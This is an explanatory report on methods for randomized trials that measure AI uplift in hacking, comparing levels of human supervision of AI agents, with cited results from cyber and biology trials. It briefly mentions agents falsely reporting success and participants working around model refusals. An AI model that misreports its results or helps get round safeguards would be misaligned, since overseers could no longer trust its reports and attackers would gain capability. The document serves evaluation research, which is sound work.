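# Levels of human supervision as treatment conditions in AI hacking uplift trials

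## What a hacking uplift trial measures

A hacking uplift trial measures how much artificial intelligence (AI) helps people carry out cyberattacks. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign them to work with or without AI, give them all the same simulated attack to carry out, and score how far each one gets. Uplift is how much access to AI changes what a person can achieve, relative to a stated comparison group. The method comes from randomized controlled trials in medicine, and researchers have also used it to study how AI affects the work of programmers, lawyers and customer service staff.

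*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience running uplift studies, calls the term "uplift" a misnomer because some of these studies find no gain from AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for such trials, prefers "treatment effect" because it doesn't imply an improvement. "Uplift" remains the common term, and it does little harm if readers remember that the effect can be zero or negative.

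Researchers assign participants at random because people who choose to use AI for hacking are probably keener on hacking, or better at it, than people who don't. If the AI users also got further, nobody could tell whether the AI or those existing differences were the reason. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference too large to be luck must come from the set-ups the researchers assigned, which are called conditions or arms. The comparison group usually gets the same task, hours and equipment, but no AI. Testing each person once without AI and then once with it is a poor substitute, because practice from the first attempt also helps on the second. The AI group also should not get a better interface or an extra training session, because the trial would then measure the combined effect of the AI and those extras.

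In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a trial of this kind on penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs by experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Everyone then had eight hours to attack an identical copy of one isolated network. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI (65 percent) got results on the network's internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without it (15 percent).

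### The simulated target and the AI

Trials need a target that participants can attack without causing harm. The simplest is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a security puzzle that the player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual competition format, in which every team receives the same puzzles and each flag earns points according to the puzzle's difficulty. Flags are easy to score because a player either has the string or doesn't.

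A single puzzle, however, tests a single skill. Real intrusions involve many steps across several machines, and a person who can manage each step alone may still fail to connect them. Researchers therefore build attack chains, which are sequences of linked tasks that simulate an intrusion. They often run them on a cyber range, an isolated simulated network for practicing or testing attacks, which NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, describes as safe and legal. One range at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI also warns that its ranges are easier than many real networks because no defender is watching and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms. A trial on such a range measures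 uplift against a passive target, which may differ a good deal from uplift against a company with a competent security team.

The word "AI" can refer to a language model or an agent. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own answers one prompt and stops. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. If the model's output requests a command, the harness can run it and feed the result back to the model, which then produces the next request. An agent is a model combined with a harness, so it can run commands and read the results in a loop without a person carrying out each step.

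A test of an agent therefore tests both the model and the harness, as Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The two can come from different companies. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study used Claude Code, a harness from the American developer Anthropic, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The harness matters in trials of supervision because it controls what the model is permitted to do. The same model can be an adviser that never touches the network or an agent that works on it all night, depending on the harness.

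### The basic estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a trial sets out to estimate. For a hacking uplift trial the basic one is a difference between two success rates:

*Δ*(A, B) = *p*(A) − *p*(B)

Here *p*(A) is the share of people who would succeed if the researchers assigned all of them to condition A, and *p*(B) is the same share for condition B. The formula has a definite meaning only when the population, the task and the time limit are specified. Novices are a different population from professional testers, and a difference that appears after one hour may disappear by the eighth as the slower group catches up. Both rates count participants by the condition they were assigned to, so a participant who receives AI and ignores it still counts in the AI condition.

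Trials also need to define "success" carefully. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's report from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. In hacking trials, both people and AI agents can report successes they haven't achieved. When Yu and colleagues had experts check the weaknesses that participants reported, the experts rejected about a quarter of the claims from the AI group and about a fifth of those from the group without AI. Counting unchecked claims would have overstated both groups' success, and the AI group's somewhat more.

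Two valid outcome measures can also lead to different conclusions. As a reference, Yu and colleagues ran the same agent once on the same network without a human. It earned 76 points for confirmed weaknesses, compared with an average of 66 for people working with AI and 27 for people without it. Yet it never got into the internal network, which most of the AI-assisted people reached. Whether the human appears dispensable or essential therefore depends on whether the outcome is points or depth of access. Researchers have to choose the main outcome before anyone sees the data, or they can pick whichever result they like. The estimand also doesn't describe any particular person, and the highest individual score in that trial, 158, came from someone who had no AI.

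### Four conditions and one novice

So far "with AI" has stood for a single condition. It can be several, depending on how closely the operator, meaning the person who uses or directs the AI, supervises it. Four conditions cover most of the range:

- In chat-only advice, the AI answers questions and the person carries out every action.
- In per-action approval, an agent proposes each action and may run it only after the person consents.
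- In goal-level direction, the person sets the objective, the agent acts freely, and the person may redirect it or take over.
- In an unsupervised run, the agent works from a fixed starting prompt to a fixed stopping rule, and nobody sends it a message, approves or refuses an action, interrupts it or takes over.

They differ in who plans, who executes, who consents and who can call a halt.

Suppose a trial recruits novices, people with ordinary computer skills and no security training. Each has eight hours on an isolated practice network to complete a five-step attack chain: find, enter, expand, locate and retrieve. A novice succeeds by completing the last step before time runs out.

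With chat-only advice, our novice asks the AI how to do the first step, reads the answer, and tries to carry it out. When something goes wrong, she has to notice, describe the problem, and ask again. She can go only as fast as she can understand the advice and carry it out herself, and she may well spend the whole day on the find and enter steps.

With per-action approval, a novice types much less. She reads each action the agent proposes and approves or rejects it. There may be a great many proposals over five steps, and she has little basis for rejecting any of them. She might read each one carefully and run out of time, or approve everything and finish early.

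Under goal-level direction, the participant states the objective once and watches the agent work. If it gets stuck at the expand step, she can tell it to try something else, or stop it, carry out a step by hand and then give control back. She can also leave it unattended, which the trial will record too if its logs are detailed enough.

In the unsupervised condition, the participant has nothing to do. The researchers write the prompt, and the agent has eight hours to complete the chain. The participant's skill doesn't affect the result, and only the agent's behavior varies between runs. The success rate is therefore the share of runs that succeed, whereas in the other conditions it is the share of people who succeed.

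### Two contrasts

A trial with these four conditions and a group without AI allows two kinds of comparison. The first is between an AI condition and no AI, for example how much further novices get with chat-only advice than without AI. That difference is uplift in the ordinary sense. The second is between two AI conditions, for example how much further novices get under goal-level direction than with chat-only advice.

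Some invented numbers show how the two relate. Say that 10 percent of novices complete the chain without AI, 25 percent with chat-only advice and 40 percent under goal-level direction. The uplift is then 15 percentage points for chat-only advice and 30 for goal-level direction, and the contrast between the two AI conditions is 15 points. In general, writing *p*(0) for the success rate without AI,

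*p*(A) − *p*(B) = [*p*(A) − *p*(0)] − [*p*(B) − *p*(0)]

so the rate without AI cancels out. It cancels only if it is the same number in both brackets, as it is within one trial. Subtract the uplift that one team found from the uplift that another team found, and the result also contains every difference between their participants, networks and models.

Only a comparison between AI conditions can isolate the effect of supervision. Going from no AI to an agent under goal-level direction gives a person both an AI and a particular way of working with it. If two AI groups have the same model, task and time, and differ only in supervision level, any difference in their results is due to supervision. But that difference is harder to detect, because two AI conditions will often have results closer to each other than to those without AI. With 100 novices in each condition, the hypothetical 15-point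 gap between 25 and 40 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 28 points. With 50 in each, the interval would include zero.

The trial by Yu and colleagues measured the uplift from AI, but not how that uplift depends on human supervision. Participants in the AI condition could supervise the agent however they liked, and together they gave it 1,131 operator inputs, including messages, approvals and interruptions. The 50-point gap in reaching the internal network therefore reflects a mixture of supervision levels. The agent failed to reach that network in its one run without human direction, which hints that direction helped, but a single run cannot establish a success rate.

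Tang and colleagues found evidence pointing the other way. They studied a 24-hour university competition in which people could consult an AI assistant, and set autonomous agents to work on the same 17 challenges. The best of 12 combinations of agent software and model scored enough to take second place overall. The researchers attribute much of the human teams' difficulty to poor prompts and to leaving out information that the assistant needed. This comparison is also confounded, because the agents had different software from the assistant and nobody assigned teams to a supervision level. The two studies leave even the direction of the effect in doubt, since a person in the loop may rescue an agent from a dead end or slow it down.

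### Who relies on the answer

Developers use such results to decide whether a model is safe to release. Many have published thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and human studies are part of the evidence on whether a model has crossed one. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon combined automated tests with expert studies involving people when it judged the model's potential for cyberattacks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes, however, that many thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities, or to automating expert work, without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI. If a developer runs a trial in which the model only gives advice by chat and then sells an agent, the trial does not measure the uplift from the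 product.

Governments, by contrast, want to know who can now mount an attack that was beyond them before, and the answer can depend on the supervision level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly statistically insignificant uplift from AI chatbots in a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organization RAND. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent later solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance. The agent also had newer models, so the change can't be attributed to supervision alone. Still, an official who had read only the chatbot result would have badly underestimated what a novice could do a few months later.

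Users change over time, as models do. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies conflate how well people perform with AI today with how well they would perform after a few years of getting better at using it. How closely people supervise the AI may also change in that time, and it can change quickly. During the 24-hour competition that Tang and colleagues observed, teams began handing larger pieces of the work to the AI.

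## What a level of supervision is

A supervision level is a combination of choices about how much of the work a person hands to an AI, fixed for one condition of a trial. A person can decide separately whether to let the AI choose the next step, whether to let it run commands, whether to check commands before they run, and whether to watch it work. Researchers who want to measure the effect of a supervision level have to describe it precisely enough for another team to build the same condition. Labels such as "copilot" or "semi-autonomous" are too vague for that.

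### Six questions

The answers to six questions largely describe a level of supervision: who sets the goal, who plans the next step, who executes it, who must approve it first, what the operator sees, and when the operator can stop or replace the agent. The table gives the answers for the four conditions.

| | Chat-only advice | Per-action approval | Goal-level direction | Unsupervised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
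| Who sets the goal? | Operator | Operator | Operator, who may revise it during the run | Researchers, in the starting prompt |
| Who plans the next step? | Operator, using the AI's advice | Agent | Agent, unless the operator redirects it | Agent |
| Who executes it? | Operator | Agent | Agent, except during a takeover | Agent |
| Who must consent first? | Nobody else, since the operator acts | Operator, for every action | Nobody | Nobody |
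| What does the operator see? | The AI's answers and the results of her own actions | Each proposed action and its result | A running record of actions and results | Nothing, since no operator takes part |
| When can the operator stop or replace the agent? | Not applicable, since the AI takes no actions | Before any action, by refusing it | At any time, by interrupting or taking over | Never; the run ends by its stopping rule |

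The researchers choose the overall task in every condition, since otherwise they couldn't compare scores. The operator controls how to put that task to the AI. Consent to commands is a separate matter only when an agent executes them, because a novice who types every command herself agrees to each one by typing it.

Teams can easily forget to specify what the operator sees. Two teams could both run goal-level direction, but one might show its operators a live log of every action and the other a one-line summary every ten minutes. Operators on both teams would have the same right to interrupt, but those who saw only the summaries would seldom know when to use it.

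Even an unsupervised run needs someone who can stop it if the agent seems likely to escape the isolated network. This is a safety measure and not part of the supervision condition. The protocol should state in advance how to count a run stopped this way, because researchers who decide afterward can make the agent look better or worse.

### Earlier scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and proposed a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and only one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 it acts without asking.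 It always reports to the person afterward at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

Per-action approval matches level 5 almost exactly. Chat-only advice falls somewhere in levels 2 to 4, depending on how many options the AI offers. Level 6 matches none of the four conditions, though a trial could add it. The problem with the scale is that its levels vary different things, first the number of options, then consent, and finally information. An agent under goal-level direction acts without asking, like a computer at level 7, but its operator can also take over, which the scale doesn't cover. The scale also doesn't distinguish an operator who sets the goal from researchers who fix it in a prompt.

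Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) address part of this problem in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split a task into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system gets a profile instead of a single number. In chat-only advice, the AI does much of the analysis but carries out none of the actions. With per-action approval, the agent does nearly all the work in all four functions, but the operator must agree before its choice of action becomes final. The profile is useful for a trial because it shows that the two conditions differ in who carries out the actions. However, it treats consent as part of choosing an action, and it leaves out goals and takeovers.

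Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do and can burden them with new coordination work. Approving actions is an example, since a novice may have to judge two hundred proposed actions in a row, which a novice using a chatbot never has to do. Being good at carrying out actions may not make someone good at judging them.

The scale closest to what a trial needs is the one that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They treat autonomy as something developers choose, separate from how capable the agent is. Their running example keeps the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request the same at all five levels, and changes only the user's role:

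- As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take control at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
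- As an *observer*, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The names of the levels can mislead. In a trial, everyone who directs the AI is an operator, but Feng and colleagues use the word only for the most hands-on role. "Consultant" is more confusing because on their scale it describes the human, and the agent takes the lead at that level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, also lists one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant and acts only when a human calls on it.

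More seriously, two of the four trial conditions fit none of the five roles. Under per-action approval, the agent does the planning, as it does for a consultant or an approver, but it can run nothing without consent. Feng and colleagues describe that restriction at the operator level, and their approver signs off only on selected actions. Goal-level direction combines a consultant's distance from the work with a collaborator's right to take over, which a consultant may not have. Each role combines particular answers to the six questions, and the trial conditions combine them differently. The framework is meant for developers designing products, so this mismatch is not a defect. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk management scheme for grading the agents that companies build for themselves, also adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher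 ones.

### Why the conditions are not doses

A drug trial may give people 10, 20 or 40 milligrams of one substance and fit a line through the results. It is tempting to treat supervision in the same way, numbering the conditions from 0 for chat-only advice to 3 for an unsupervised run and writing

*p*(*d*) = *α* + *βd*

where *d* is the number of the condition, *α* is the success rate with chat-only advice, and *β* is the change in that rate per level. A model with one slope can squeeze a finding out of a small trial. It also assumes that every step adds the same amount.

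The six questions give us no reason to expect equal steps between levels, because the changes from one level to the next have no common unit. From chat-only advice to per-action approval, the agent takes over the execution and most of the planning. From per-action approval to goal-level direction, the main change is that the agent no longer needs consent for each action. From goal-level direction to an unsupervised run, the agent loses the operator who could redirect or rescue it.

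Fitting a straight line across supervision levels can hide how the levels differ. Suppose 25 percent of novices succeed with chat-only advice, 20 percent with per-action approval and 40 percent under goal-level direction, and that 30 percent of unsupervised runs succeed. With groups of equal size, the best-fitting line rises by 3.5 points per level, but success actually falls by 5 points, rises by 20 and then falls by 10. A reader who saw only the slope would conclude that autonomy helps a little, and would miss that constant approvals lowered success and that the person in the goal-level condition raised it.

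Even the weaker assumption that more autonomy always helps, or always hurts, is doubtful, because an operator who moves from per-action approval to goal-level direction doesn't simply have less control. She loses the right to approve each action but gains the right to carry out steps by hand.

Feng and colleagues rely on such an ordering in their "assisted evaluation" test. The agent first tries the task alone. If it scores below a set threshold, a user helps it a little more in each round until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level of autonomy. This procedure makes sense if extra help never hurts, but they acknowledge elsewhere that a user who can't follow very complex material may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. The test also measures how much help an agent needs to pass, whereas a trial estimates how often people succeed at each level of supervision.

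Older research on automation gives a reason to expect the best results at intermediate levels of supervision. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment on a simulated control task, examines the idea that intermediate levels of automation keep operators involved, so they know what is going on and perform better when they have to step in. If the same holds for hacking agents, success would rise and then fall along the scale, and the fitted line might be flat.

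Ranking the levels by exposure still makes sense for some purposes. A company can reasonably demand tighter controls on an agent that works unattended, because it can do more before anyone notices. But this ranking doesn't predict who will finish an attack chain.

A trial should instead estimate a separate success rate for each condition and compare pairs that the researchers named in advance. This takes more participants than fitting one slope, but the slope needs fewer only because it assumes most of what the trial is meant to find out. To isolate the effect of consent, researchers should also permit takeover in both per-action approval and goal-level direction, or in neither, because otherwise the comparison mixes the effects of consent and takeover.

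### "Human in the loop" as a treatment

Separate success rates are of little use if nobody can tell what the conditions were. In the theory of causal inference, the relevant requirement is called consistency. Write *Y*(*a*) for the outcome a person would have under condition *a*, *A* for the condition she actually gets, and *Y* for the outcome that researchers observe. Consistency then means that

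if *A* = *a*, then *Y* = *Y*(*a*)

A novice's observed result in condition *a* is *Y*(*a*), the result that condition would give her. This does not hold when *a* is a label for several different treatments, because *Y*(*a*) then has no single value.

The standard illustration is surgery, which VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) discuss in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. A patient may do well with one surgeon and badly with another, so "her outcome under surgery" is undefined until someone names the surgeon. They write *Y*(*a*, *k*) for the outcome under version *k* of treatment *a*. Researchers can ignore the versions only if

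*Y*(*a*, *k*) = *Y*(*a*, *k*′)

for every person and every pair of versions, or in other words if the version makes no difference to the outcome. When it does make a difference, as *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* puts the problem, researchers are comparing different treatments under the same label.

The label "human in the loop" fits four of the five roles that Feng and colleagues describe, from a user who plans everything to one whom the agent contacts only for a password. It also covers the trial conditions of chat-only advice, per-action approval and goal-level direction.

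Suppose that two teams each run a condition called "human in the loop" with the same kind of novices, the same model and the same network, and that the success rates are those invented above. One team gives 80 percent of its participants chat-only advice and 20 percent goal-level direction, choosing at random who gets which. The other team reverses the proportions. Their results are

0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 percent

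0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 40 = 37 percent

Each team then compares its figure with the 30 percent success rate of unsupervised runs. One team reports that removing the human slightly raises the success rate and the other reports that it lowers it, although both calculated correctly.

VanderWeele and Hernan show that results like these still have a causal meaning. In a randomized trial, the ordinary difference between groups estimates the effect of assigning people to the label and letting each of them receive whichever version of the treatment they would have received in that trial. For a patient who can't choose her surgeon, this may be the effect she needs to know. The trial by Yu and colleagues estimates an effect of this sort, the effect of giving people with that background an agent and letting them supervise it as they please.

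But the number applies only to one mix of versions. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that a treatment can do better on average under the current mix even though some rarely used version of the alternative would do better still. For the team with mostly chat-only participants, for example, unsupervised runs outperform the "human in the loop" condition by 30 to 28, but goal-level direction, a version of that condition that few participants received, reaches 40.

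Almost any treatment has variations if one looks closely, so researchers must decide how much detail is enough when they define one. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop early and mothers who continue for months, with or without other food for the baby. Some epidemiologists think the demand for precision has gone too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that if every cause must be a specific intervention, researchers can no longer treat obesity as a cause of death, since exercise and liposuction may both reduce weight but affect mortality differently.

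That complaint is fair for obesity, which no researcher assigns to anyone. It has little force in a trial, where the researchers build the conditions and can describe them. Changing the color of the approval button also creates a different version of the treatment, but they don't need to record that. They can reasonably stop once the remaining differences are unlikely to change the main outcome.

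### The record to publish

By that standard, researchers running a supervision trial should publish nine entries for every condition, including an unsupervised run, where some entries will be "none".

| Entry | What to publish | Across conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier, settings and dates of use | Identical |
| Harness version | Identifier, tools, memory and safety filters | Identical wherever there is an agent |
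| Permission settings | What the agent may run with and without consent | Different by design |
| Starting prompt | Full text, including standing instructions | Same description of the task; other wording differs only where the supervision level requires it |
| Operator instructions and training | Scripts, practice tasks and hours | Same hours and same teaching about the task wherever there is an operator |
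| What counts as one action | A definition with an example | Identical |
| Allowed inputs | Which messages, approvals, refusals, interruptions and takeovers the operator may use | Different by design |
| Time and cost limits | Hours on the clock and a cap on use of the model | Identical |
| Stopping rule | What ends an attempt, apart from the operator's own decision | Identical |

Researchers often can't fill in the entry for model version. Several of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed weren't sure which version their participants were using. One, who worked on a cybersecurity study, saw a public model refuse requests more often after an update and could no longer access the earlier version. System prompts, safety filters and add-on tools can also change without notice.

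If the model is updated during a trial, the groups remain comparable only if the update reaches all of them at the same moment, and the result then describes a changing system. Supervision trials are especially prone to uneven updates because unsupervised runs need no participants, so a team can easily leave them until the end, when the model may have changed. Teams should spread these runs over the same weeks as the human sessions.

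A model update may affect some conditions more than others, even if it reaches them all at once. If the model refuses a request, a human operator can rephrase it, but an agent working from a fixed prompt has no one to do that. As a remedy, Paskov and colleagues report that developers could guarantee a fixed, labeled version for the length of a study, though this depends on the developers' goodwill.

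An action needs a more careful definition than it usually gets. Suppose an agent needs 200 commands to finish the chain. If each command is one action, the operator makes 200 decisions, but if the agent may submit a script of 20 commands as one action, she makes ten, each much harder to judge. Both set-ups are "per-action approval", and they could easily produce different results. A workable definition of an action is a single request that the harness carries out as a unit, with a published limit on how much it may contain.

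Time limits raise a similar choice. If every condition gets eight hours, an agent that waits for approvals will take fewer actions than one that doesn't. The trial should let that delay affect the results, because it is part of what approval does to an attack, and an equal cap on actions would hide it. Researchers should still report how many actions and how much paid model use each condition consumed, so that readers can tell whether a condition failed because it was slow or because the agent did poor work. Reports do omit such basic facts. Another interviewee complained that developers' published reports often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week.

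Training can't be identical across conditions, because participants who will never have an agent don't need to learn how to take over from one. The closest match is to give every group the same hours of training and the same lessons on the network, and vary only the drills on the AI. The chat-only condition is the hardest to compare with the others because its AI has no tools. Any difference between it and the agent conditions may be due to tools as much as to supervision, so researchers should hold fixed whatever else they can.

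### What the 2026 guidelines require

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines, the principles behind them and a catalog of things that can go wrong. Its strongest guidance is on versions. It recommends keeping the same model version throughout the study and checking whether changes to the AI system affected the results. Even the lowest of its four tiers of openness requires researchers to report the model, its version, its settings and how they handled prompts.

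Under the guidelines, researchers should use tools such as activity logs and screen recordings to track how people use the AI, and should share their instructions and prompts. A supervision trial has to adapt the guidelines' rule against unequal interfaces, because an approval button is part of the treatment. Interfaces should match across conditions except where one of the six answers requires a difference.

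The example given of a compliance rule is that a participant should use the assigned AI tool for more than 80 percent of tasks. This checks whether people used the AI. A participant who was assigned to supervise closely but approved everything without reading it would pass, so the rule can't establish adherence, the extent to which people worked at their assigned level of supervision.

Reporting guidance is weakest for degree of autonomy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticizes earlier standards for giving no guidance on how to document it, but none of its own 33 guidelines calls for documenting it either. The words "supervision level" appear once, in a list of facts about the study setting such as location and environmental conditions, and don't refer to supervising an AI. The closest it comes to a requirement is recommending that researchers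 share a completed checklist from CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI, two medical standards that cover human-AI interaction but assume a clinical treatment that stays the same throughout. A team could therefore follow all 33 guidelines without making clear whether its agent needed permission to act.

The omission is probably because the guidelines are meant for trials that compare people who have AI with people who don't, where supervision is only a detail. The guidelines do acknowledge that more autonomous systems may change how people and AI interact in ways the framework can't fully account for, and that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research.

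The gap is easy to close by stating the supervision level in the guidelines' model sentence for reporting results, which already has a blank for the "AI access condition". With the invented rates used above and 100 novices in each condition, the sentence might read: "Among novices attacking a five-step practice network, assignment to goal-level direction, with takeover allowed and no consent required, raised the success rate by 20 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32) over eight hours, compared with assignment to per-action approval without takeover."

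## Chat-only advice

In the chat-only condition, the AI returns text and has no connection to the target. The participant types every command or pastes it from the chat window, and the AI has only the information about the network that she gives it. Researchers can set this up with an ordinary chatbot, but many chatbots can now also search the web, read uploaded files and run code on the vendor's computers, and users can often choose among several models. Each of these features changes how much of the work the AI does.

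### The record for a chat-only condition

The table fills in the nine entries of the published record for the trial of novices on a five-step chain.

| Entry | Chat-only advice |
|---|---|
| Model version | One model, with its exact identifier and settings |
| Harness version | The chat software, with web search and file upload on and code execution off; the same safety filters that the public gets |
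| Permission settings | The AI cannot reach the target or the participant's computer |
| Starting prompt | The chatbot's standing instructions, plus the task description used in every condition |
| Operator instructions and training | Four hours, including practice in writing requests and reporting results |
| What counts as one action | One command or script that the participant runs, with the same size limit as for agents |
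| Allowed inputs | Any number of messages, files and screenshots |
| Time and cost limits | Eight hours, and the same cap on paid model use as elsewhere |
| Stopping rule | The participant completes the last step or runs out of time |

Code execution is the feature most likely to blur the chat-only condition. Suppose a novice copies a file from a machine on the practice network and uploads it to a chatbot that can run code. The chatbot can write and run a program to analyze the file, fix any errors and return a finished answer. It has then done part of the attack itself, without touching the network. Researchers should therefore turn code execution off when comparing supervision levels, but leave it on and log each use when testing the product as sold.

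File upload makes a smaller difference, but it helps people who can't describe what they see. A novice who doesn't understand an error message can send a screenshot of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 60 percent of the people with chatbots uploaded images. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and chatbots. It is a good model of how to specify a chat condition. Participants could switch freely among models from three named companies, and the researchers blocked all others. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, so the training couldn't favor one group.

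Researchers need to control web search mainly in the comparison group, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had the group without AI use Google's "Web" tab for searches, which leaves those answers out. Without such a rule, the comparison group also gets some help from AI.

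Offering the chat-only group several models is more realistic but makes the comparison with other conditions less clean. Zhang and colleagues offered many models because a determined person could check one against another or combine them. They added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through the study, though only 11 percent of participants used it. If one model refuses a request, a participant with several can also try another. But if the agents in the other conditions all run on one model, the chat-only group should have only that model.

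Researchers should also state whether participants can copy and paste between the chat window and the machine they attack from. Security rules for isolated networks may forbid it, and a novice who has to retype a long script will make mistakes unrelated to the quality of the advice.

### RAND's randomized trial

The most direct evidence on chat-only hacking comes from a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. They sorted participants into skill tiers, from novices to technical users, and gave AI access to a randomly chosen half. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants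 used the models as chatbots and had eight hours.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three attack chains from beginning to end. Estimated uplift was generally statistically insignificant in every skill tier. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains could not have revealed much difference in completion. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Because the 157 participants were divided by both skill and condition, these figures are compatible with either no effect or a large one.

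Aguirre and colleagues also report that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither result is statistically significant. Both also compare only people who finished, and random assignment doesn't ensure that the finishers in the two groups are equally able. Suppose 4 of 40 novices finish without AI, each in six hours. With AI, four equally able novices each finish in two hours, and seven weaker ones, who would otherwise have failed, each finish in five. The average with AI is 3.9 hours, so finishers look about 1.5 times faster, although AI made the able ones three times faster.

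A measure that includes every participant avoids this problem. Hong and colleagues measured the time until each participant succeeded or the study ended, and found that the chatbot group grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

Novices in the RAND trial gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going, in contrast to an "execution" boost that would help equally on every task. A tool that gets people started creates new attackers even if it doesn't make existing ones much better. They therefore advise developers to avoid enabling would-be attackers, and companies to expect more persistence from the attackers they already face.

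But uplift can shrink along a chain even if AI helps equally with every step, because few people in either group reach the later steps. For example, if novices who reach any given step have a 30 percent chance of completing it without AI and a 45 percent chance with AI, the gap between the groups is 15 percentage points at the first step, about 11 at the second (20 percent against 9) and about 6 at the third (9 percent against 3). Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by starting some randomly chosen participants in the middle of the chain, with the earlier steps already done.

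The biology trial gives the onboarding explanation some support, because chat advice seems to help novices start tasks more than it helps them finish. Hong and colleagues found that more people began the tasks with chatbots than without them, and that the chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But only 5.2 percent of the chatbot group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without chatbots.

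### Refusals

Half of the RAND participants with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. About one in five people in the AI group therefore spent a fair amount of their time responding to refusals.

Whether that time should count depends on the research question. If researchers want to know how much a public chatbot helps a novice, refusals are part of the condition, because a novice at home meets them too. If they want to know what the model could contribute once someone has got around its safeguards, they should remove as many safeguards as they can. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it would help with authorized testing without frequent safety interruptions. The uplift they found is not directly comparable with RAND's,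 both for this reason and because their participants had an agent.

Refusals also depend on how people ask. In the hacking competition Tang and colleagues studied, 91 percent of refusals occurred in chats with people who had little or no experience of AI. One participant had simply asked for the target's social security number. Autonomous agents running the same models on the same challenges did not have this problem. Refusals made up only 19 of the nearly 700 AI errors the researchers coded, but several participants called them the most frustrating part of using the assistant.

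Refusals complicate comparisons between supervision levels. A novice's blunt request may trigger a refusal when an agent's more technical wording of the same step would not, so part of the gap between chat-only advice and an agent may come from safety filters. Researchers should log every refusal, the number of follow-ups, and whether the participant got an answer, switched models, or gave up. They should also keep participants who met refusals in the analysis, because dropping them would leave mostly the more skillful prompters in the AI group.

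### Skill and the value of advice

The RAND trial's gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for skilled people suggest that chat advice helps novices more. Basque, Doria and colleagues found a similar pattern in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) in *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference. They recruited 48 people, of whom 24 described themselves as novices and 24 as experts. Each person analyzed two programs of similar difficulty and had AI help with one of them, chosen at random. Participants then explained in writing how to get each program's flag, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

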